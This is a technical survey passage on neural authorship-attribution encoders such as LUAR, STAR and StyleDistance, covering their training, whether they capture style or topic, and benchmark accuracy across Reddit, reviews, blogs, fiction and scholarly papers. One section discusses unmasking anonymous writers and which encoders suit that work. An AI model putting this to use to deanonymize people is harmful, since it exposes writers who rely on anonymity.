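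With eight texts per candidate, STAR picked the right Reddit user out of 1,616 in 80% of cases, and PART did so in 52%. The comparison favors STAR because its training data included other users from the same Reddit dataset, while PART's included no Reddit posts. On a set of fan fiction problems that neither model had trained on, STAR was right 80% of the time and PART 62%.

### Chosen negatives and language models

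The other approach is to fill a small batch with texts that are hard to tell apart. SADIRI, a 2024 encoder, was trained this way, and *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* describes its successor, SADIRI-v2. The training data for SADIRI-v2 contain two documents by each of 197,559 authors. For each author, the developers picked the two documents least alike in meaning, and dropped the author if a general-purpose sentence encoder gave the pair a cosine of 0.2 or more. SADIRI-v2 therefore cannot match the pair by topic. The developers then clustered all the documents by vector similarity and made each cluster a batch, so that the negatives are usually close to the query.

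SADIRI-v2's larger models train on batches of only 16 authors, which gives 30 negatives per query. These 30 are harder than LUAR's 254 if they are similar enough to the query. At LUAR's temperature, a positive with a cosine similarity of 0.80 gets a probability of 0.08 against 30 negatives at 0.79, compared with 0.37 against 254 negatives at 0.75.

SADIRI-v2 also replaces RoBERTa with large language models of 0.6 to 12 billion parameters. Its developers left the original weights unchanged and trained only small added matrices, a technique called LoRA. In a test where the query and the author's known text were long documents of different genres, LUAR ranked the right author in the top eight for 7.2% of queries, and the original SADIRI did so for 26.0%. SADIRI-v2 reached 27.5% with its smallest language model and 42.1% with its largest. Switching to a language model therefore added little by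 itself, and most of the further gain came from size. SADIRI's large lead over LUAR is harder to explain, because SADIRI had a bigger network, longer inputs and more varied data as well as harder negatives. The largest model takes about 20 times as long as RoBERTa-large to train and six times as long to encode a text.

### Getting more out of the encoder

A transformer such as BERT processes a text in a series of layers, and LUAR uses only the last layer's output. MultiLUAR, a version by Alshomary and colleagues, adds a projection after the initial token vectors and after each of the six layers. It computes the contrastive loss separately for each of the seven and trains on the average. To compare two collections, it combines the seven similarity scores. The researchers reasoned that different layers represent different aspects of language, from vocabulary to sentence structure. After training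 on Reddit, the layers were relatively better at representing word forms and syntax than meaning, whereas the original SBERT model was weakest on word forms.

MultiLUAR beat LUAR in all six cases where the training and test data came from different sources. The biggest gain came from training on fan fiction and testing on Amazon, where the mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.264 to 0.444. When the sources were the same, MultiLUAR did better on Amazon and slightly worse on Reddit and fan fiction. Some of the gains are too small to mean much. With training on Reddit and testing on Amazon, MultiLUAR scored 0.607 and a retrained LUAR scored 0.585, a smaller difference than the one between the retrained LUAR and the 0.556 reported in the original LUAR paper.

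Kulumba and colleagues, in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026), argue that the bottleneck is how models compare texts. They trained models from the same pretrained network with the same data and loss, changing only the comparison method. One model averages the token vectors into a single vector per text. Another uses late interaction, which keeps separate vectors for short stretches of text, finds each one's closest match in the other text and adds up the scores. According to Wang's survey, the right author was in the top 20 for 12.1% of queries with averaging and 49.7% with late interaction. Yet simple features such as punctuation density were equally easy to read off from every layer of every model, including one with no authorship training.

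If every layer already contains these features, MultiLUAR's extra projections may help mostly by giving the system more ways to extract them. LUAR averages the tokens in each excerpt, so it probably loses some of the same detail.

### Training without author labels

Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*, train a style encoder called LUSR without author labels. They define style as whatever a paraphrase changes. One language model paraphrases a Reddit post, and a second reconstructs the original from the paraphrase and two vectors computed from the original, one from a fixed encoder of meaning and one from the style encoder. Training adjusts the style encoder to make the reconstruction more accurate. Since the paraphrase and the meaning vector already supply the meaning, the style vector is most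 useful if it captures how the original was worded.

LUSR's training never compares authors, so it has no incentive to recognise people by their interests. The style vector could still pick up content, because storing a fact there would improve the reconstruction if both the paraphrase and the meaning vector missed it. The researchers also used account names to select the data, sampling 16 posts from each of 63,184 authors and balancing the sample across groups of similar authors. They built LUSR mainly to detect machine-written text, but it also works on authorship, with an AUC of 0.74 against LUAR's 0.78 when deciding whether two texts had the same author.

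| Encoder | Starting network | Training data | Contents of a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR (2021) | Small sentence encoder, all weights trained | Reddit, 1 million accounts | 2 collections by each of 128 random authors |
| PART (2022) | RoBERTa-large, fixed, with a trained LSTM on top | Books, blogs, emails | 2 texts by each of up to 2,048 authors |
| STAR (2023) | RoBERTa-large | Books, blogs, Twitter, Reddit; 73,466 authors | 16,384 texts |
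| MultiLUAR (2025) | As LUAR, with seven projections | Reddit, Amazon or fan fiction | As LUAR, but smaller |
| SADIRI-v2 (2025) | Language models of up to 12 billion parameters | Eight web sources; 197,559 authors | 2 texts by each of 16 authors, grouped by similarity |
| LUSR (2026) | RoBERTa-large | Reddit posts and machine paraphrases | No comparison between authors |

### Which encoders are in use in 2026

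LUAR is still widely used five years after its publication, but the name covers several encoders. Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues call it a recipe, meaning an architecture and a training process that produce a different encoder for each dataset. Scores reported for "LUAR" in different papers may therefore come from different versions.

*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 models, including two versions of LUAR trained on Reddit, LUAR-MUD and LUAR-CRUD, on 96 datasets. On the four English datasets that tested finding an author's other texts, LUAR-CRUD came first with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.78, followed by LUAR-MUD at 0.76 and STAR at 0.67. RoBERTa-large, with no training on authors, scored 0.61, and counts of function words scored 0.43. Pretraining on ordinary text evidently gives an encoder much of what it needs for this task, and contrastive training adds to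 it.

No model was best at everything. STAR was better than LUAR at grouping texts by author, genre and similar labels, and the researchers think this may be because its training data is more varied. The two LUAR versions and STAR had nearly the same overall score. CISR, which is trained on different authors in the same conversation, and StyleDistance, which is trained on artificial sentence pairs, were much worse at finding authors but less affected by subject matter.

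Developers also reuse LUAR's training method with newer networks. In *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings*, Sung, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced LUAR's text encoder with Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, to find where the author changes within a document. The Mistral version did better than a standard DeBERTa system on some kinds of text and worse on others, and combining the two usually gave the best results.

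LUAR's advantage does not extend to other languages. On French, Italian, Polish and Spanish texts in the *STEB* comparison, LUAR-MUD had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.32, while DeBERTa-v3-large, an English model with no authorship training, reached 0.48. The two multilingual encoders, MSR and mStyleDistance, scored lower than LUAR-MUD.

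## Do the embeddings capture style or subject matter?

LUAR's training rewards an encoder for detecting an author's lasting interests, such as fly fishing, as readily as lasting habits of style. An encoder could therefore do well in training by matching topics, then fail to recognise the same person writing about another subject.

*Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen, 2022) uses comments from 100 subreddits, Reddit's topical forums. Topic reveals a lot about authorship in this sample. In the test data, two comments by the same person came from the same subreddit 55% of the time, compared with 2% for two randomly chosen comments by different people. A program that checked only whether two comments shared a subreddit would score a same-author pair above a different-author pair in 54% of comparisons and tie in 45%. If half the ties count as correct, its AUC would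 be about 0.77, without any information about style.

### Comparing people in the same conversation

Wegmann and colleagues trained RoBERTa on pairs of comments, half of them by one author and half by two. They made three versions of the training data. The same-author pairs were identical in all three, but the different-author pairs came from anywhere in the sample, from one subreddit or from one conversation. They then tested each encoder on new authors under the same three conditions. The table gives the AUC:

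| Different-author pairs in training | Tested on pairs from anywhere | Tested on pairs from one subreddit | Tested on pairs from one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (RoBERTa as released) | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| From anywhere | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| From one subreddit | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| From one conversation | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The encoder trained without topic control has an AUC of 0.79 on random pairs, only slightly higher than the hypothetical subreddit check. Its AUC falls to 0.58 when the two people are talking to each other.

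Topic tends to point to the wrong answer in that last test. The two texts in every different-author pair come from the same conversation, but this is true of only 27% of the same-author pairs, so a program that matched texts by shared conversation would have an AUC of about 0.14. The encoder's AUC of 0.58 is therefore evidence that it had learned some style even without topic control.

Training on pairs from the same conversation fixes this, because topic doesn't distinguish the two authors. The resulting encoder scores about the same on all three tests. It scores 0.08 lower than the uncontrolled encoder on random pairs and 0.11 higher on pairs from the same conversation. Training on pairs from the same subreddit works nearly as well.

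Drawing different-author pairs from the same conversation only partly controls for subject matter. It requires data with conversation labels, which novels and product reviews lack. It also doesn't control the same-author pairs, so two comments by one person may still share a subject. And people in the same conversation still reveal facts about themselves. For example, Wegmann and colleagues note that a comment mentioning "my husband" and another mentioning "my wife" are unlikely to be by the same person.

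One test of what the best encoder had learned sorted 14,756 comments into seven clusters by their vectors. About 46% of same-author pairs fell into the same cluster, compared with 20% for random clusters of the same sizes. In one cluster, 97% of the comments had no final punctuation mark, compared with 37% elsewhere. Another contained most of the comments with a lowercase "i" for "I", and a third collected comments with one particular kind of apostrophe character. These features reflect style rather than subject matter, though the apostrophe may depend on the writer's phone or software and so change with the device.

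### The style-or-content test

High accuracy on authorship does not show which cues an encoder used, so Wegmann and colleagues also built a test that sets style against content directly. It works as follows:

1. Take two sentences that mean the same thing in different styles, such as "gonna be late, sorry!!" and "I apologise, but I will be late."
2. Make the first sentence the anchor and the second the wrong answer.
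3. For the right answer, take a sentence in the anchor's style about something else, such as "that pizza was sooo good".
4. Encode all three sentences and compute the cosine between the anchor and each answer.
5. Count the encoder as correct if the sentence in the same style has the higher cosine.

There are two possible answers, so an encoder that placed sentences at random would score about 0.5. A score well below that means the encoder usually puts the paraphrase closer to the anchor than the sentence in the same style. An encoder that responded only to meaning would score about 0.

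RoBERTa scored 0.05 before authorship training. It was then trained on groups of three comments. Each group had an anchor, another comment by the same author and one by someone else. This raised its score to 0.24 without topic control, 0.32 with subreddit control and 0.42 with conversation control, so even the best encoder failed more than half the time. That encoder did well on formality (0.69) but poorly on simple versus complex wording (0.24), contractions (0.04) and digits in place of letters (0.03). Contractions and digits are especially hard because the wrong answer can differ from the anchor by only a character or two.

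The test has two known weaknesses. An encoder could score well merely by pushing apart sentences that share content, so Wegmann and colleagues read the result alongside the authorship scores. The test also assumes that the anchor is closer in style to the right answer than to its own paraphrase, but the data guarantee only that the anchor is, for example, less formal than the paraphrase. If the paraphrase is only slightly more formal, it may be the closer match in style, so a perfect score may be impossible.

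In an easier version of the test, the encoder had to match two sentences to two others by style, and none of the wrong matches shared content. Surprisingly, RoBERTa's score fell from 0.80 before authorship training to between 0.71 and 0.73 after it. Training to recognise authors seems to have made the network less sensitive to style, although Wegmann and colleagues found that many of the items it got wrong were ambiguous.

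### Training on sentences that differ only in style

Account names are an indirect way to teach style. *StyleDistance* (Patel, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a model on pairs of sentences that differ in style but have nearly the same meaning. GPT-4 wrote 100 pairs for each of 40 style features, including active voice, contractions, emojis, long words and sarcasm. One sentence in each pair had the feature, and the other lacked it or had less of it. The prompts used topics from random web pages to vary the subjects. Graduate students checked a sample and agreed with the labels 92% of the time.

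The training examples are triplets, as in Khan and colleagues' account-linking system. Suppose that the feature is active voice:

- The anchor is an active sentence about a designer handbag.
- The positive is an active sentence about tropical diseases.
- The negative is the handbag sentence rewritten in the passive.

The encoder can lower its loss only by moving the handbag sentence towards the disease sentence and away from the handbag sentence's paraphrase. In half the triplets, the negative is a paraphrase of the positive instead, so the encoder also learns to separate styles when the content differs. Patel and colleagues trained one version on these triplets alone and another on an equal mix of the triplets and the Reddit data from Wegmann and colleagues.

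On the style-or-content test, the mixed version scored 0.29 and the purely synthetic one 0.31, compared with 0.22 for Wegmann and colleagues' encoder and 0.03 for LUAR. LUAR's score means it almost always put a paraphrase closer to the anchor than a sentence in the same style. The Wegmann encoder's 0.22 is lower than the 0.42 above mainly because Patel and colleagues gave five features equal weight, while formality and complexity made up nearly nine-tenths of the original test.

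Forty features cannot cover every writing habit, so Patel and colleagues tested whether the synthetic version could handle features left out of its training. Its score fell from 0.31 to 0.22 when they removed the tested features, and to 0.18 when they also removed all related features. Some of the ability therefore carries over to new features.

However, an encoder that captures style in this sense is not necessarily good at recognising people. On four sets of authorship verification problems from 2011 to 2015, the mixed version had an average AUC of 0.64 and Wegmann and colleagues' encoder 0.56, where guessing gives 0.5. Patel and colleagues did not run LUAR on these problems. One reason for the low figures may be that the synthetic triplets are single sentences, from which the encoder can learn what active voice is but not which habits a person keeps over time.

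Other developers have combined the two kinds of training. According to Wang's survey, they trained STAR further in a 2024 study, using negatives that resemble the query in content. Its accuracy at attributing blog posts was 44.7%, compared with 39.3% after ordinary further training.

### No encoder is good at both

The *STEB* benchmark by Rivera Soto and colleagues includes tests of content independence, which extend the style-or-content test to 11 datasets. LUAR-CRUD, which was best at finding an author's other texts, scored only 0.106 on these tests. The table compares it with STAR, CISR (Wegmann and colleagues' conversation-trained encoder), StyleDistance and all-mpnet-base-v2, a general-purpose sentence encoder. The last two columns come from PAN, a yearly series of text forensics contests, and give the AUC for deciding whether two passages have the same author.

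| Encoder | Finding an author's other texts (MRR) | Content independence | Same author? Topic helps | Same author? Topic cannot help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR-CRUD | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| STAR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| StyleDistance | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| CISR | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.44 |

None of the 40 models did well on both of the first two measures, and the PAN columns show why this trade-off matters. The sentence encoder, which was not trained to recognise authors, does as well as LUAR when topic helps but worse than guessing when it cannot. When topic cannot help, LUAR still does modestly better than guessing, and CISR does best.

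Guessing would score 0.5 on the content-independence tests that have one anchor and two possible answers. In other tests, the encoder must match two texts to the right two out of three. There are six possible matchings, so guessing would succeed about one time in six. The scores are useful for comparing encoders, but 0.106 cannot be read as a fifth of the chance level. The comparison also favours StyleDistance, which had trained on two of the 11 datasets. Without those two, its lead over CISR shrinks to about two percentage points.

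The four datasets behind the first column do not control for topic, so some of LUAR's lead there may come from recognising what people write about, though the benchmark doesn't measure how much.

### Evidence that style is also there

A low content-independence score means that content outweighs style when the two conflict, but the embeddings may still capture style. The most direct way to check is to remove the content from the texts and see what the embeddings still pick up.

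In *Idiosyncratic but not Arbitrary*, Zhu and Jurgens trained a RoBERTa encoder to decide whether one person wrote two short texts of up to 100 tokens. They used Amazon reviews by people who had reviewed at least two kinds of product, and Reddit posts from people active in more than ten subreddits. Half of the same-author pairs and half of the different-author pairs matched in product category or subreddit, so a shared category was no clue to the answer. They then repeated the training with parts of the text hidden or scrambled, and got these AUCs:

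| What the encoder received | Amazon | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Function words only, content words masked | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Content words only, function words masked | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| All the words in random order | 0.86 | 0.73 |

Hiding every content word (nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs) lowers performance by only about 0.05, so a lot of what identifies these writers lies outside those words. Content words alone still do slightly better than function words alone. Topic could explain this, but content words also reflect preferences, such as "terrific" over "great". Both masked versions also kept the punctuation and the positions of the missing words, which carry style too, so neither version isolates style or content.

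In the first of three kinds of test on encoders built to the LUAR recipe, Wang and colleagues masked words in the training data only, then tested on ordinary text. Masking all content words removed nearly half the tokens but lowered the mean reciprocal rank only slightly in most cases, and masking just the nouns made almost no difference. For the encoder trained on fan fiction, masking either all nouns or only proper nouns improved the results on all three kinds of text. About 35% of the nouns in fan fiction are proper nouns, compared with about 20% in the other two datasets. The encoder trained on unmasked fan fiction had apparently been relying on the names of characters and places, which are useless outside the stories they come from.

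Masking does not always help. Wang's survey reports gains mainly for simple models based on counts of words or characters, and losses for most neural encoders. It also reports an experiment on Guardian articles in which the known and questioned texts had different topics. Masking proper nouns raised accuracy from 70.4% to 80.3%, while masking common nouns gave 69.1%. On film reviews, where the topic did not change, masking common nouns lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. Common nouns evidently reflect some of a writer's preferences as well as the subject.

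The second test by Wang and colleagues went the other way, removing style and keeping content. They had a language model paraphrase each query sentence by sentence, kept the half of the documents whose meaning had survived best, and searched for the author again. They did the same with SBERT, the kind of sentence encoder that LUAR starts from. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank:

| Text | LUAR, original | LUAR, paraphrased | SBERT, original | SBERT, paraphrased |
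|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 0.263 | 0.026 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.266 | 0.025 | 0.165 | 0.069 |
| Fan fiction | 0.325 | 0.139 | 0.203 | 0.167 |

Paraphrasing cuts LUAR's score by about 90% on Reddit and Amazon, much more than it should if LUAR matched people mainly by subject. On fan fiction, LUAR keeps over 40% of its score, which fits the finding about names, because paraphrases usually preserve names.

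This is good evidence that LUAR needs style, but weaker evidence about how much it uses topic. One program wrote all the paraphrases, so it probably gave them a common style unlike any of the authors'. That style could mislead an encoder that used both style and topic, even though the topic was still there.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the test with encoders trained on different numbers of Reddit users. Paraphrasing lowered the mean reciprocal rank by 0.169 from 0.188 for the encoder trained on 100,000 users, by 0.237 from 0.263 for one million, and by 0.261 from 0.293 for five million. They suggest that the encoders improve at least partly by becoming more sensitive to style. According to Wang's survey, a larger training set may also make an encoder easier to disrupt. But paraphrasing removed about 90% of the starting score in each case, so the proportional sensitivity did not increase.

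In the third test, Wang and colleagues used labelled texts unrelated to Reddit and checked how well each encoder could tell whether two groups of texts had the same label. SBERT did better on financial news labelled by topic, while LUAR did better on a collection labelled by style, which included Shakespeare, the Bible, song lyrics and social media posts. The styles in that collection also differ in subject, which should have helped SBERT, so LUAR's lead is probably not due to topic.

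These results don't contradict Wegmann and colleagues'. An encoder can learn a good deal of style and still let a shared subject override it. How much of each it learns depends on the training data. In an experiment described in Wang's survey, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa to tell styles apart using parallel translations of the Bible, which express the same content in different wording. When content revealed the correct label in training, the classifier was 94.9% accurate on similar passages but only 55.3% accurate once content was no longer a clue, where guessing gives 50%. When content was no help in training, accuracy was about 87% on both tests. The network could learn style, but it learned little when content was enough to get the answer.

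### Does the difference matter to an anonymous writer?

Relying on topic can help when the goal is to unmask an author. Wang and colleagues point out that a person who discusses only a narrow range of subjects on a forum may be easy to identify by subject alone. Both texts come from the same subreddit in 55% of same-author pairs, which suggests that many people stick to familiar subjects. If someone opens a second account to write about the same hobby, illness or employer, an encoder like LUAR uses both style and topic to match the accounts. Removing topic from the encoder would make this person harder to find.

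If someone uses a throwaway account for a subject they never mention elsewhere, a matcher that relies on topic is likely to miss them and may rank someone who regularly writes about that subject first. Accuracy can fall sharply even with traditional features. Wang's survey describes a 2026 study of 4,697 Reddit users who use emojis, in which 27 classical style features gave about 87% accuracy in determining whether two samples had the same author. That accuracy fell by 26.6 percentage points when the training and test texts came from different subreddits. Twenty measures of emoji use started at a lower accuracy, 79%, but hardly changed, so emoji habits can still help identify a writer who changes subject.

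Sometimes all the candidates write about the same thing, as when a company looks for the author of a complaint among the staff of one department. Topic can't separate them, so the relevant figures are for pairs from one conversation. An AUC of 0.69 means that about 310 of every 1,000 wrong candidates would outscore the true author. That figure comes from comparing single comments, and longer samples would do better. Encoders with topic control are the natural choice here. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, needed to group students' forum posts by style and compared four ways of measuring it, not including LUAR. They chose StyleDistance because it best separated pairs of posts by the same student from pairs by different students.

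An investigator seldom knows in advance whether the writer has changed subject, but can run both kinds of encoder and compare the lists. The range of topics in the known writing also matters. Wang's survey describes a 2014 experiment by Sapkota and colleagues in which a classifier had to attribute texts on a topic it had not seen. With four known documents per author, it did better in all 24 comparisons when those documents covered several topics instead of one. The experiment used traditional features, but embeddings made from varied texts should benefit too. Changing the subject probably protects people less if they have already written about many subjects under their own names.

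## How accurate is matching on reviews, blogs, fiction and scholarly papers?

An encoder's accuracy depends on how closely the test texts resemble its training texts. Investigators usually have to apply a model to a new kind of text without further training, which is called zero-shot transfer, because few of them have thousands of labelled authors from the newsletter or forum in question. The tests below range from 50 to 111,396 candidates, and from a few sentences per author to a whole story, so results can be compared within a test but seldom between tests.

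### LUAR on Reddit, Amazon and fan fiction

Rivera Soto and colleagues trained three LUAR encoders, one each on Reddit comments, Amazon reviews and fan fiction (amateur stories about characters from existing books, films and games). They then ran every encoder on all three kinds of text:

- The Reddit test had 111,396 candidates, with 16 comments per user in the query and 16 later ones in the candidate's sample.
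- The Amazon test had 35,000 reviewers, with 16 reviews on each side.
- The fan fiction test had 16,456 authors with exactly two stories each. One story was the query and the other represented the candidate, and the encoder read essentially all of both.

The table gives R@8 in percent. The last column is for TF-IDF, which compares word counts and gives more weight to rare words. Here its weights come from the same kind of text as the test.

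| Tested on | Trained on Reddit | Trained on Amazon | Trained on fan fiction | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 65.6 | 23.7 | 12.1 | 10.3 |
| Amazon | 68.9 | 82.5 | 28.9 | 31.6 |
| Fan fiction | 41.6 | 36.4 | 50.9 | 31.4 |

The Reddit encoder did more than 80% as well on reviews and fan fiction as the encoders trained on those texts. Transfer in the other direction was poor, and the fan fiction encoder found the right Reddit user for 12.1% of queries, barely more than TF-IDF did. Rivera Soto and colleagues concluded that neural authorship encoders are not universal in general, because how well they transfer depends on the training data.

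"Learning Universal Authorship Representations" attributes Reddit's advantage as training data to its size and range of topics. As evidence for the role of topics, the paper compares LUAR with TF-IDF, which it treats as a stand-in for matching by topic. When LUAR was trained and tested on the same kind of text, it found the right author 6.3 times as often as TF-IDF on Reddit, 2.6 times on Amazon and 1.6 times on fan fiction. Shared vocabulary is therefore of little use for matching authors on Reddit, so an encoder trained there has to learn features other than vocabulary.

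The effect of training set size is less clear. LUAR did almost as well on fan fiction when trained on 100,000 Amazon reviewers (36.4%) as when trained on 100,000 Reddit users (36.7%), so Reddit had no clear advantage at equal size. Adding more Reddit users helped more than adding more Amazon reviewers, possibly because Reddit's topics are more diverse, but the added reviewers had also written fewer reviews each. The encoder trained on fan fiction had only about 24,500 training authors, so it may have transferred poorly partly because it had too little data.

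Adding Reddit comments to the fan fiction training data raised R@8 on fan fiction from 50.9% to 57.5%, and adding them to the Amazon training data raised R@8 on Amazon from 82.5% to 84.8%. But both mixed encoders did worse on Reddit than the one trained on Reddit alone. Rivera Soto and colleagues also tried hiding random pieces of words in the Amazon reviews during training, so that the encoder could not depend on any one of them. With 45% of the pieces hidden, R@8 on Reddit rose from 23.7% to 26.4%, still far below the Reddit encoder's 65.6%.

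These figures date from 2021, and the version of LUAR that people now download does better. Alipoormolabashi and colleagues measured 82% on the same Reddit users, well above the original 65.6%, but they do not explain the difference.

### Reviews

*Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification* (2025) compares how well seven neural encoders detect whether two texts have the same author. LUAR did best on Reddit and Amazon and was competitive on fan fiction. Gram2vec, which describes a text by human-readable grammatical features, did worse than every neural encoder but better than guessing.

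Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, ran a stricter test on 2,144 Amazon reviewers. Each review was about 700 words long, and no reviewer had two reviews in the same product category. The researchers compared two reviews by each person and an equal number of pairs by different people, then repeated this ten times with new random choices. They used existing encoders without training any of them on these reviews.

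| Encoder | AUC |
|---|---|
| LUAR-MUD | 0.961 |
| LUAR-CRUD | 0.955 |
| STAR | 0.936 |
| LUAR-MUD, converted to another software format | 0.890 |
| LUAR-CRUD, converted to another software format | 0.890 |
| CISR | 0.876 |

Each reviewer's two texts were about different kinds of product, so matching by product could not have produced these scores. This is some of the best evidence that LUAR matches writers by more than their subject. The test does not rule out matches based on personal details that appear in both texts, such as a husband, dog or home town. The scores are much higher than LUAR's 0.61 on the PAN passages where topic cannot help, probably partly because the texts are longer and because people in the PAN test wrote about the same subject as one another.

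The converted versions of LUAR scored about 0.07 lower than the originals, a larger gap than that between LUAR and STAR. Anyone who installs a copy of an encoder should therefore test it on texts by known authors before relying on published figures.

Older film review tests are too easy to show which encoders are better. The IMDb corpus has 271,000 reviews by 22,116 users, but most researchers use a subset of 62 users with 1,000 reviews each. *Capturing Style in Author and Document Representation* (2024) describes attribution on this subset as more or less solved because it has so few authors.

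### Blogs

The Blog Authorship Corpus, the standard collection for blogs, has 681,000 posts by 19,320 bloggers. *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) used it to check that LUAR could recognise real bloggers before using LUAR to judge how well language models imitate them. The check used 50 bloggers with at least 250 posts each, and the average post had 207 words. The posts were written between 1999 and 2004, more than ten years before the Reddit comments in LUAR's training data.

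Sawant tested a Reddit encoder on 2,500 pairs of writing samples by the same blogger and 2,500 pairs by different bloggers. The AUC was 0.76 when each sample was one post and 0.96 when each sample was five posts combined into one vector. The encoder therefore works on blogs, but a single post gives only moderate evidence of authorship.

The 2,500 same-author pairs came from only 50 people, about 50 pairs each, so the sample is smaller than the number of pairs suggests. All 50 were prolific, and the test did not control for topic. Sawant gives an AUC of 0.54 for TF-IDF, which would suggest that shared vocabulary hardly helped, but the paper attributes this figure to real posts in one place and to machine-written text in another.

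The average cosine between two different bloggers also rose with the amount of text, from 0.40 with one post each to 0.63 with five. So a cosine of 0.6 is well above average for two different bloggers with one post each, but slightly below average with five.

Alipoormolabashi and colleagues used the same corpus for a much larger search, with 9,000 candidate bloggers, 16 posts per candidate and 10 posts in each of 2,500 queries. They also searched 20,000 fan fiction authors with 7,500 queries. The table gives R@8:

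| Encoder | 9,000 bloggers | 20,000 fan fiction authors |
|---|---|---|
| LUAR | 97% | 53% |
| MPNet, trained further on Reddit authors | 96% | 30% |
| StyleDistance | 68% | 16% |
| SBERT, no authorship training | 61% | 28% |
| CISR | 45% | 9% |

LUAR ranked the right blogger first for most queries, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.90. But bloggers are easy to find in general. SBERT, which encodes meaning, found 61% of them, compared with 15% of Reddit users. Bloggers probably return to the same friends, jobs and places, and an encoder can use those details in this test. StyleDistance and CISR, which give less weight to content, scored well below LUAR. LUAR's 97% applies to someone who blogs anonymously about the same life they describe under their own name. It is too high for someone whose anonymous blog leaves that life out.

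### Fiction

Fan fiction is harder than blogs for all five encoders, although in Rivera Soto and colleagues' test each author's sample was a whole story. Part of the reason may be that a story's subject depends on its fandom, the source it borrows from. Stories by one author can therefore have different characters and settings, and stories by different authors can share them. PAN's organisers use the fandom as the domain in their verification contests, and Wang quotes their description of it as "a mixture of topic and literary genre". A drop in accuracy between fandoms therefore does not show whether topic or genre caused it.

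Fiction also contains dialogue in invented voices. *Distinguishing Fictional Voices* (2024) tests whether encoders can tell the characters in a novel apart by their quoted speech. In one experiment, LUAR did better than SBERT in only 4 of at least 24 novels. In another, which used only quotations with an explicitly named speaker, it did better in 8. LUAR, which is trained to recognise authors, may do badly because one person wrote all the characters, or because what characters talk about identifies them better than how they talk. In some novels, though, the voices differ enough in style for LUAR to do better.

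There is less evidence on published books. *Capturing Style in Author and Document Representation* introduces a test set from Project Gutenberg, a free library of out-of-copyright books, containing the first 200 sentences of ten works by each of 664 authors. It mixes novels, plays and essays from different eras, so period and genre also help to separate the authors. Cosine Delta also benefits from such differences in any collection that spans centuries. A fairer test of style would use novelists of one period and genre, with different books by each author as query and candidate.

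### Scholarly papers and the problem of topic

Researchers tend to publish repeatedly on the same subject, so an encoder can match two papers by one person by topic alone. Topic is difficult to keep out of a test. Wang's survey reports that a model using only content words reached an AUC of 0.95 on a benchmark labelled cross-topic.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *HALvest-Contrastive*, built a test set that reduces this problem. It comes from HAL, a French open-access archive from which they collected 778,000 papers in 56 languages. The test set uses only the English text and consists of triplets of short passages:

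- The anchor is a passage from one paper.
- The positive is a passage from a different paper by exactly the same set of authors.
- The negative is a passage from a paper in the same field that shares no authors with the anchor's paper.

They also built an unrestricted version, in which the positive could come from the anchor's own paper, and tested both versions with BM25, a standard search-engine formula that scores passages by the words they share. Guessing would pick the positive over the negative 50% of the time. With four-sentence passages, BM25 did so 79.3% of the time in the unrestricted version and 68.4% in the restricted one. With eight sentences, the figures were 89.1% and 78.2%.

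BM25 kept almost two-thirds of its advantage over guessing, though the researchers describe the drop as a collapse. The restricted test still has some topic clues, but they are weaker than in the unrestricted version. A RoBERTa encoder trained on the restricted triplets was right 88.1% of the time with four sentences, so it learned a good deal that word matching misses. An encoder trained on unrestricted triplets scored 87.0% on the same test, so restricting the training data made little difference.

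### One vector per text or many

Kulumba and colleagues used this test set to compare averaging, which reduces a text to one vector, with late interaction. In its basic form, late interaction keeps a vector for every token and adds up the best cosine that each query token finds in the candidate text:

$$\text{MaxSim}(a,b)=\sum_i \max_j \cos(a_i,b_j)$$

Here $a_i$ is the vector of the query's *i*-th token and $b_j$ is the vector of the candidate's *j*-th token.

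Averaging token vectors can make different texts look identical. Suppose the query has two tokens with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Candidate A's tokens have the same two vectors, while both of candidate B's tokens have the vector (0.71, 0.71). The averages of all three texts point in the same direction, so each candidate has a cosine of 1 with the query. MaxSim gives A a score of 1 + 1 = 2 and B a score of 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.42, so A ranks first. Similarly, a writer who alternates very short and very long sentences can have the same average sentence length as one who writes only medium ones.

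A variant called patch-level late interaction averages each short run of neighbouring tokens, such as every two, into a patch and compares the patches. The researchers trained each version from the same network, ModernBERT, with the same data and loss. The table gives R@20 in percent. The test set has about 14,300 triplets of four-sentence passages, which average 133 tokens each.

| Sentences per passage | One averaged vector | One vector per token | One vector per two tokens |
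|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 28.0 | 28.4 |
| 4 | 12.1 | 48.5 | 49.7 |
| 6 | 16.3 | 60.3 | 61.6 |
| 8 | 21.1 | 69.0 | 70.6 |
| 10 | 24.6 | 74.0 | 76.0 |

Late interaction finds the right authors three to five times as often as averaging, but the averaged vector may have been at a disadvantage in training. All the models used a temperature of 0.5, which the researchers chose because MaxSim adds up many cosines and so produces large scores, whereas a single cosine cannot exceed 1. At that temperature, with 256 negatives, even an encoder that gave the positive a cosine of 1 and every negative −1 would assign the positive a probability of only 0.18. LUAR's temperature is 0.01, and the usual range for passage search is 0.05 to 0.1.

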